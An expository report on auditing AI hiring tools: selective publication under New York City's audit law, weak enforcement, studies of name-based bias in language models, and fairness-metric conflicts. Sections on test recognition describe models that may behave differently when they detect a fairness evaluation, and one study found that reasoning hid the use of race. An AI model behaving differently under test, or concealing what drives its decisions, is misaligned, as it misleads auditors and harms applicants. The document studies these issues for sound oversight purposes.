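The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.80, although people in the audit industry had told researchers in a related study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.80 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the interviews make this the most plausible explanation for at least part of the pattern. They put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination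 case could cost far more, so employers had a clear incentive to hide bad results.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. This result is closer to the earlier one than it appears, because the earlier 2.3% failure rate was per ratio and a full audit has up to 23 ratios. If each ratio failed independently at that rate, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one failure. The larger collection also includes only published audits, so it doesn't rule out selective publication either.

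The quality of the data was often a bigger problem than the ratios. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone in the unknown category belonged to the same group:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.90. If another 20 people of unknown sex were all women, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 54.2%, depending on how many of the 20 were selected. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio would be between 0.75 and 1.08. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could check might have been below 0.80. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing people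 were distributed like everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. When employers have too few records of using a tool on real candidates, auditors may use "test data", meaning data from any other source. About 16% of the reports did so, and their methods varied widely. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will produce similar results for every group regardless of how the tool behaves. The law also allows employers that use the same tool to pool their records, so a published audit might show little about the employer that published it. These are documented measurement failures, but the reports don't show whether anyone meant to mislead.

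Firms also presented the audits as proof that tools were unbiased, although the law did not give them that role. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases."

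### Weak enforcement

Employers were unlikely to be penalised for selective publication. After auditing the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to its 311 hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

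Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed any employer that had not published one.

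The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

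Some employers responded by giving up the tools, at least in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that they did so even without enforcement, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. The law doesn't require anyone to measure human recruiters' selection rates, so nobody can tell from the audits whether discrimination rose or fell.

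### Making a test harder to game

A regulator could keep a standard data set so that firms can't choose favourable data. Raghavan and Kim point out that the regulator would have to collect new data for almost every product, since a model that scores video interviews needs videos, while one that scores questionnaires needs answers to those particular questions. A more modest reform would let an independent auditor draw a sample from the employer's own records and fix the groups and cutoffs before seeing any results. That would prevent much of the selective testing, but the auditor would need access that employers often refuse, or don't have themselves when a vendor runs the software.

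An auditor who tests a system after release doesn't have to guess who will apply. Testing after release also makes it harder for a system to behave well only during the test, which is a particular worry with language models. Meta's settlement with the US government over housing advertisements relies on this kind of continuing check. But some applicants will have lost out before anyone finds the problem, and an auditor can't fully check the model's accuracy without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. It makes sense to test both before and after release, because the two tests catch different failures.

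An auditor can also use several measures at once. Raghavan and Kim propose that firms report how accurate a model is overall, how accurate it is for each group, and whether its scores mean the same thing for each group. For example, if a model gives some men and some women a 70% chance of staying in the job for two years, about 70% of those men and 70% of those women should stay that long. Comparing accuracy between groups would expose an employer that chose women, but not men, by lottery.

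More measures leave fewer ways to pass without improving the model. But the accuracy measures depend on records of past performance, so prejudiced ratings will distort them. Some measures also conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that if good performance is more common in one group, no imperfect model can give scores that mean the same thing for both groups and also have equal error rates. A regulator must then decide which measure takes priority. If firms make that decision after seeing their results, extra measures just give them more results to choose from.

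It's less clear what legal protection a firm should get for passing. Raghavan and Kim argue that an audit should never give a firm immunity, because immunity would make manipulation much more profitable. Wright and colleagues worry that firms will hide their results if they have no protection at all. Both seem right, and a law could address both concerns by protecting firms from extra penalties for disclosing a disparity without protecting the practice that caused it. The law could also make disclosure harder to avoid by requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and by keeping every audit in a public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues suggest. This would work only if employers could no longer decide whether the law covers them, so Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers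 say they give the result.

### When aiming at the test helps

A firm that cares only about avoiding lawsuits might replace a model with a ratio of 0.60 with an equally accurate one with a ratio of 0.95. The firm's selfish motive doesn't make the women hired as a result any worse off. The same is true if the firm drops a useless requirement or advertises more widely. These examples are a good reply to the claim that Goodhart's law makes every target pointless.

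The reply applies only to responses that improve outcomes for applicants. Adding well-qualified people to a test set, or withholding a bad audit, does nothing for applicants and may make things worse by reassuring everyone else. A regulator can try to make these responses harder than improving the model, but whether it succeeds depends mostly on who controls the data and whether anyone checks.

Even a developer that improves its model has no reason under the test to continue once it passes. If the minimum ratio is 0.80 and the developer reaches 0.81, it gains nothing more under that rule by finding an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.95. A duty to choose the least discriminatory of the equally good models would remove this stopping point, but it would be harder to enforce because usually only the developer knows which models it rejected.

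## Whether audits of language models predict how they behave in use

A developer can run a paired audit of its own language model in an afternoon, without deceiving employers or waiting for callbacks. Researchers have published many such audits. The most direct way to check whether they predict how models treat job applicants would be to audit a screening system and compare the result with the same system's decisions about real people. None of the experiments below does this, but they show how much an audit's result changes when researchers change the question, the surrounding detail or the type of answer. All of these are likely to differ between a test and an employer's software.

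### Fourteen models and one question

In June 2026 Gao and colleagues audited 14 models, testing each on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. They wrote four pairs for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

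GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. Of the other 1,396 pairs, 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black one. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these gaps remained significant after correction for testing 14 models. Two more favoured Black names less clearly, and four showed no detectable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men over women by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

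Anyone who thinks matched applicants should get the same answer should object to both patterns. A model that rejects someone for having a white name treats that person differently because of race, whatever earlier models did.

The reversal suggests that developers changed something in training. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which reflects the discrimination of the society that produced it. Developers then train it further to behave acceptably. Gao and colleagues suggest that this second stage pushed models past equal treatment and has since brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026.

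But the study doesn't test this explanation. Only one of its models dates from 2023, and the models differ in size and data as well as in their later training. Two of Meta's Llama models came out within months of each other in 2024. The smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger had no detectable racial gap. Testing the explanation properly would require auditing the same model before and after the second stage of training.

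Whatever the cause, an audit of one version of a model is a poor guide to how the next will behave. If an employer had learned in 2023 that its model favoured white applicants, and had added a few points to Black applicants' scores to compensate, a later software update could have made the disparity worse.

### When the format changes the answer

Other audits had found bias in both directions, sometimes in the same model. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) suspected that the results depended on the format of the question. The study used 600 requests for charitable help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that signalled the claimant's race and sex. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

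When the models rated requests separately, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had a small advantage. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white ones, and Black claimants did about as well as white ones. The effects are tiny (0.067 places is one place lost in every 15 rankings), but the direction of bias an auditor reported would have depended on which format they used.

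Models divided the money differently depending on how obvious the audit was. In the transparent version, the requests were identical apart from the names, and the typical model split the money equally every time. In the disguised version, the claimants' stories differed too. Equal splits fell to 2% of the race comparisons, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of the $2,500 that each of four claimants would receive in an equal split. Claimants whose problems had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had caused their own problems.

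Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities models produce under more realistic conditions. The models may recognise the test, or they may have learned to respond carefully to prompts that resemble bias tests in their training data. Lukk also considers a more charitable explanation, that an equal split is the right answer to identical requests, but points out that the same principle should hold when the comparison is less obvious.

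Some of the increase could also be noise. The $121 is an average of absolute gaps, which ignores their direction, so chance differences can only raise it. They can add little when nearly every split is equal, but much more when the stories differ.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe making a related mistake in an earlier draft. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random draws from a bell curve are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two draws, so chance explained nearly all of the ratio.

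### Looking for the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal that Lukk reported also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They put 40 different names on each of 36 invented profiles, 12 each for hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers sent 40,726 requests, including checks and follow-ups.

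The study's main test, chosen before any data were collected, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. The test detected no reversal. The gap differed between the formats by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal of the size that Lukk reported. Lukk had also found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants and not for Black ones, so a comparison of Black and white applicants was not the most likely place to find a reversal.

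The researchers had also planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and of women with men, across three domains and three formats. None was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked that their method was sensitive enough by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and testing whether their usual analysis recovered them.

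| Disparity planted | Disparity estimated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates are close, but the intervals for the two smallest disparities include zero, so an auditor who didn't know about them could not have reported them with confidence. The disputed effects are about the same size. The check shows that the study would have detected a large disparity, but not that it would have detected one of the size Lukk found.

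The equivalence tests are better evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants had an advantage of 0.047 points, and the data ruled out one above 0.084, just inside the margin. The first set of hiring rankings could rule out only differences between Black and white applicants above 0.174 places. Vohra and Ravikiran disclosed that they collected 3,000 more rankings after seeing that result. The combined data ruled out differences above 0.052 places. The rankings of loan applicants and patients were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the published size.

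The rating result is weaker evidence of no effect than "none of 36" suggests. The estimated advantage for Black applicants is 0.047 points (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), in the same direction as Lukk's and about half as large. Lending shows almost the same advantage (0.016 to 0.074). Neither result remained significant after the correction, but a small advantage fits these data at least as well as no advantage does, as the researchers acknowledge. The yes-or-no hiring decisions are stronger evidence of no effect, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points and an interval that excludes gaps much above half a percentage point.

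The study also differs from Lukk's in ways that could explain the missing reversal. Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank applicants equally, so their study would miss any bias that appears only when a model must put one person first. They also sent Lukk's original aid requests to their own five models. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Requests for charity may bring out a difference that résumés don't, although 12 profiles per domain is a small sample for generalising about résumés.

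### Whether models recognise the test

To measure how often the models recognised a test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a fresh session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. In one version of the question, the model chose from five answers, one of which was a test of fairness or bias. In the other, it answered in its own words. The table gives the share of ranking requests that the models identified as fairness tests.

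| What differed between the applicants | From a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Only the race signalled by the name | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Race and qualifications | 70% | 2% |
| Qualifications, with all names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The requests in the last row, a control, compared no groups, but the models still picked "fairness test" from the list 74% of the time, so the list must have prompted much of the apparent recognition. When the models described requests in their own words, they nearly always identified the transparent audits, almost never identified the disguised ones, and never called a request about a single application a fairness test. This suggests that recognising a test didn't affect the ratings and yes-or-no decisions, though a model's later description of a request doesn't establish what affected its original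 answer.

It is harder to tell whether recognition changes decisions. The models always ranked applications equally when they differed only in race, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties needn't mean that the models were concealing a racial preference. The instructions allowed ties, and two otherwise identical applications deserve one. We therefore can't infer from the ties how a model would choose between applicants who differ in other ways. Lukk used a different control, in which claimants gave different reasons for needing help, and the models rarely split the money equally. A hobby is the better control because people commonly treat reasons for needing help as relevant to who deserves money.

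Other research suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that models asked to tell tests from real use do so well above chance, and that altering their awareness of being tested changes their behaviour, in directions that vary between models. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in most of the models tested. That bias came from the models' own values and was unrelated to applicants' race or sex, so the result may not apply to hiring.

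*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why gender bias changes when a prompt looks like a test. Bias tests in the training data differ from ordinary text, and a model may respond differently to anything that resembles them without representing that someone is testing it. An auditor who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because under either one, a prompt that looks like a test is a bad substitute for the prompt an employer uses.

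### Adding the details of a real job

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with a simple audit and made it more realistic. In the simple audit, models screened information-technology résumés under different names and were told not to discriminate. The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had racial gaps of about two percentage points or less.

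The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men. Removing the phrases on Meta's page about valuing people from all backgrounds made little difference.

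The details interacted in ways that would have been hard to predict. Requiring the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap that Meta's details had produced, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

An employer would not have found the problem by reading the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's group changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

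This is the clearest evidence here that a good result in a simple audit can fail to predict a model's behaviour under other conditions. The models are old by current standards, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no comparable gap in newer ones. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, with no company details and no limit on how many people to accept, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias under those conditions. To learn whether developers have fixed the problem, someone would have to test the newer models with the fuller prompts.

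The reasoning setting matters in newer models too. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two of the models they tested, the advantage for Black applicants in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on a word-association test, but warns that reasoning might only make the models better at that test. An employer that turns reasoning off to save money therefore can't rely on an audit done with reasoning on.

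### After the names are gone

Many employers remove names before screening. A paired audit that changes only the name would find no difference in these cases, because the model would receive two identical résumés. Other parts of a résumé can still reveal the applicant's group.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how much of this information survives. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, for a total of 620. The work history, qualifications and stated language (always English) stayed the same. Only a short passage about community activities and interests changed. It used explicit, moderate or subtle cues to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, and one version omitted the passage.

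Nine open-weight models correctly identified applicants' backgrounds 76% of the time overall and every time when the cues were explicit. With subtle cues, success ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 69% for the best. Deleting the language field would be easy to automate, but it would therefore not make a résumé anonymous. An employer would have to delete whole passages and lose the information they contain about the applicant.

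A model that can infer someone's background might not use it. When Chen and Xiao asked models to score suitability out of 100, any shared effect of background across the models was smaller than 0.13 points.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. Outcomes varied with the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed, which were typical of different groups. When the models compared these résumés with one that lacked such details, the best-placed group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points above the worst-placed group's. Résumés with cues for Chinese men did best, while those with cues for Indian and Malay applicants tended to do worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce these differences.

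The studies differ in country, models and groups, but language is a plausible reason for the different results. Tan and colleagues let language vary, and in a separate check where it was the only difference, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested. They excluded advertisements that required a particular language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as useful for doing business in Singapore. An audit can't settle whether that counts as bias or as a reasonable inference, which is the same question that arose over controls in a regression.

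Karvonen and Marks found that résumés mentioning an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, did better than those mentioning Georgetown or Emory. They used a separate set of examples to locate patterns in the open models' internal activity that corresponded to race. Neutralising those patterns removed most of the college gap, which suggests that the models were responding largely to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

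### Ties, forced choices and the order of the list

Chen and Xiao also had the models choose between pairs of résumés. When they forbade ties, a comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity vanished. When forced to choose, the models had tended to pick whichever résumé came first, and had also preferred some passages for reasons that had little to do with ethnicity.

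Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, and it is spurious as a measure of how differently the models value the groups, because a forced choice makes a résumé rated 80.0 beat one rated 79.9 every time. But an employer with one vacancy has to choose one applicant. If the employer lets the model break ties, the forced choice is closer to what applicants will experience, and a trivial preference could have a large effect. The version that allows ties is the better guide if the employer breaks them at random or passes them to a recruiter.

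The order in which applicants are listed affects their ranking even when ties are allowed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the study supports the claim that position mattered about as much as any group difference, but not that it mattered more.

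*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite preference, for the résumé shown second. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Because the preference runs in opposite directions in different studies, no general correction for order will work.

Researchers balance the order in which applicants are listed, so that a model's preference for the top of the list favours no group on average. But an employer's software may list applicants by date or alphabetically. If early applicants come disproportionately from one group, that preference creates a disparity between groups that an audit with a balanced order would miss.

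### Whether models pick the better candidate

A model that ignores names may also ignore qualifications. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of résumés built so that one candidate was better. They started with a résumé that met every requirement in a real job advertisement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table gives the share of correct choices for four of the models. Each range covers results for résumés written by two models.

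| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most models' errors were failures to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then looks at the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on real résumés from an online forum, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

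Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right response was to decline to choose. Most models chose a candidate more than 10% of the time when the résumés contained signs of race or sex, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When the researchers made the models choose, several selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

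A paired audit can find no difference between names because the model's decisions don't respond to qualifications either. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but its yes-or-no answer was still yes every time. If deleting essential skills doesn't change a decision, changing a name probably won't either. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested likewise shortlisted everyone. A model that accepts all applicants passes any paired audit, just as a lottery passes a comparison of selection rates. An audit of yes-or-no decisions should therefore check that the decisions respond to qualifications, and should use enough borderline résumés for a name to make a difference.

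### From one-word answers to working software

Gao and colleagues required a one-word answer with the temperature set to zero. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable word, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others.

Suppose a model has an 80% probability of answering "yes" under one name and 60% under another. At temperature zero, where it always gives the most probable answer, it accepts both applicants and the audit finds no difference. If the employer's software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the second applicant's chance is 20 points lower. The audit can also exaggerate a difference. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the model accepts one applicant and rejects the other at temperature zero, although the gap under sampling is two points. Over thousands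 of résumés these errors partly offset each other, so the audit is still informative, but the gap it finds may differ from the gap in use.

Many employers don't ask language models to accept or reject applicants. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the main commercial use of language models in hiring is now matching people with vacancies, through recommended-job feeds, written explanations of why a job suits someone, and chat. A person who never sees a vacancy doesn't apply for it, so isn't counted in the employer's selection rates.

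Free text is harder to audit. A model might summarise the same career as "steady" under one name and "unambitious" under another, and leave the decision to a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for name-based differences in résumé summaries and concentrates on unusual cases. One badly unfair summary in 50 would barely change the average over all summaries, but it could keep the person it describes from getting the job.

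When a software agent carries out a task in several steps, each step can pass a test that the whole process fails. Suppose that three stages each advance 50% of the men who reach them and 46% of the women. The ratio at each stage is 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. After three stages, 12.5% of the men and 9.7% of the women remain, a ratio of 0.78, which fails it. A later stage could also correct an earlier stage's errors, for example by checking the evidence again.

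There is little direct evidence on which of these happens. Despite its name, AgentFairBench uses only a single request in each condition, as Morla and colleagues state. The model may write out an imagined panel discussion or request more information, but it then decides without receiving any. Across four models, disparities did not generally grow as the instructions became more elaborate, though the researchers note that their sample was too small to rule this out.

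They did find a small difference in hiring scores. In four of the 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction, the groups' scores differed consistently. The gap between the highest and lowest group was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and white men's names scored lowest each time. In one of the four, the model advanced white men 50% of the time and Black women 65%, a ratio of 0.77. But this came from only 24 profiles, and one more decision in the white men's favour would have raised the ratio above 0.80.

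*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes a setup closer to an agent system. Three copies of a model, in roles such as recruiter and technical lead, screen candidates, and three more make the final decision. Researchers can record the votes at each stage and see where a gap between groups appears. The setup still leaves out the human recruiter, who may follow the output, ignore it or look only at the first few names.

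### What a clean audit establishes

Suppose an auditor sends 20,000 varied résumés through an employer's own screening system, each under two names, and finds that the system responds properly to qualifications and that the name changes the interview rate by 0.3 percentage points, with an interval well inside a one-point margin. The auditor can then conclude that, for résumés like these and with the present model, prompt and settings, the average effect of the name is smaller than one point. The audit would rule out, at the screening stage, a gap as large as the 2.1-point average that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers.

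An audit that finds no average difference between names does not show that every applicant would get the same answer under either name. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of names that signal caste in India, but one model scored an otherwise identical résumé at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Such examples show that an average near zero is compatible with large differences for individuals. They are not evidence of bias against a caste, because Roy and colleagues picked them out after seeing the data and other examples went the opposite way.

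The result also would not cover groups that the names don't signal, such as older or disabled applicants, or cues elsewhere in the résumé. The system could still exclude most of a group through an unjustified requirement like Dial's strength test. The conclusion no longer applies once the vendor changes the model or the employer rewrites the prompt.

An auditor can reduce some of this uncertainty by testing the whole system as the employer has configured it, repeating the test after each change, and comparing the results with selection rates among real applicants. Someone who has access only to the underlying model, through a developer's public interface, can test just one component of that system. The results are still useful to the developer, but they are weak evidence about a particular employer's system.

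A failed audit deserves similar scrutiny. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions as a check, Black applicants now appeared to score about a third of a standard deviation lower than white ones. This happened because the schedule that assigned names to applications had accidentally put more of the Black names on weaker profiles. When the researchers compared the same applications under different names, the gap was almost exactly zero.

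## Whether outcome tests can be written into rules for AI systems

Statistical tests for discrimination can contradict one another, so an auditor could measure a hiring system without error and still not know whether to pass it. A developer who turns one test into a rule needs to know what to do when another test gives a different result.

### A perfect screener that fails

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 from group A and 40 from group B are qualified. A perfect screener selects exactly those 100 qualified people. A paired audit finds no difference, because changing the name on a résumé doesn't change whether the applicant is qualified. A regression that controls for qualification finds no disparity either. But group B's selection rate is 0.67 times group A's, so the screener fails the four-fifths rule.

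The table shows some ways to reach 0.80. A mistake means selecting someone unqualified or rejecting someone qualified.

| What the screener does | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Mistakes | Treats equally qualified people alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects exactly the qualified | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 | yes |
| Adds eight unqualified people from B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 8 | no |
| Rejects ten qualified people from A | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 10 | no |
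| Selects all the qualified and 30% of the unqualified | 72 | 58 | 0.81 | 30 | yes |

Adding people from group B or rejecting people from group A satisfies the ratio but fails the other two tests, because equally qualified people have different chances of selection. The screener in the last row passes all three tests by selecting people much less accurately. If the employer has exactly 100 interview places, it must replace five qualified people from group A with five unqualified people from group B, which makes ten mistakes.

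The employer could also recruit differently. If 16 more qualified people from group B applied, the perfect screener would select 56 of the group's 116 applicants, and the ratio would be just above 0.80. But a rule that applies only to the screener can't require this, since the screener doesn't decide who applies.

This doesn't show that the ratio is the wrong test. The example assumes we know who is qualified, but a real employer relies on something like supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors overlooked 20 qualified people in group B, the screener isn't perfect, and the ratio is the only one of the three tests that gave any sign of the problem.

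### Why the conflict is general

Real screeners make mistakes, and that creates a further conflict over how the mistakes fall. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false-negative rate)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. The false-negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the screener rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects.

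The identity follows from counting. In a group of *n* people, the screener correctly selects np × (1 − false-negative rate) of them. Multiplying this by (1 − precision)/precision gives the number it wrongly selects, and dividing by the n(1 − p) unqualified people gives the false-positive rate.

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect screener with the same precision and false-negative rate for both must therefore have different false-positive rates, unless it never selects a qualified person. Suppose the screener in the example now has a precision of 80% and finds 80% of the qualified people in each group.

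| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 12 of 40 | 8 of 60 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be selected as one from group B. Someone in group B could reasonably call that unfair, and the developer could reasonably reply that selected applicants from both groups are equally likely to be qualified.

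Chouldechova wrote about scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, where a false positive can keep someone in jail. The best-known data come from COMPAS, a score used in US courts. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) gives two-year reoffending rates in these data of 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants. At these rates, a score with 65% precision and a 35% false-negative rate for both groups would wrongly label as high-risk 38% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 22% of the white defendants who did not.

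The result of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, mentioned earlier, is the equivalent for scores. They asked for three things. Scores should mean what they claim, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are qualified in each group. Qualified people should have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and so should unqualified people, *y*. If scores mean what they claim, a group's average score equals its base rate:

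px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

For a base rate of 60% this gives y = 1.5(1 − x), and for 40% it gives y = 0.67(1 − x). Both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

These results rule out exact equality but not a tolerable approximation. If the base rates were 50% and 48%, the screener in the table would have false-positive rates of 20% and 18.5%, a difference many people would accept. The conflict matters most where the recorded outcome differs greatly between groups, which is also where people argue most about whether the record is fair.

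### How software made 0.80 a pass mark

Programmers often meet the four-fifths rule through fairness toolkits, code packages for measuring and reducing bias in models. Watkins and colleagues examined several in February 2022. The documentation for Aequitas stated that any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 "will be deemed fair" and would pass the audit. A tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 recommended the same range. The hiring-software company pymetrics, in its toolkit audit-AI, wrongly described four-fifths as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and offered the test for uses outside employment.

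Aequitas also applied the range to other measures, such as false-positive rates, where it makes little sense. Rates of 1% and 1.3% would fail because their ratio is 1.3, while rates of 40% and 49% would pass.

Some toolkits can then repair the data until the ratio passes. Watkins and colleagues object that a legal remedy depends on finding out why the disparity arose, and the repair skips that step. They also worry that a firm can use a passing ratio to avoid a more demanding investigation.

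Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. It suggested no threshold and warned users about moving a measure from one setting to another. But people who have to decide whether to release a model want a number, and will take one from elsewhere if they aren't given one. One data scientist who couldn't find a threshold in Fairlearn used the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

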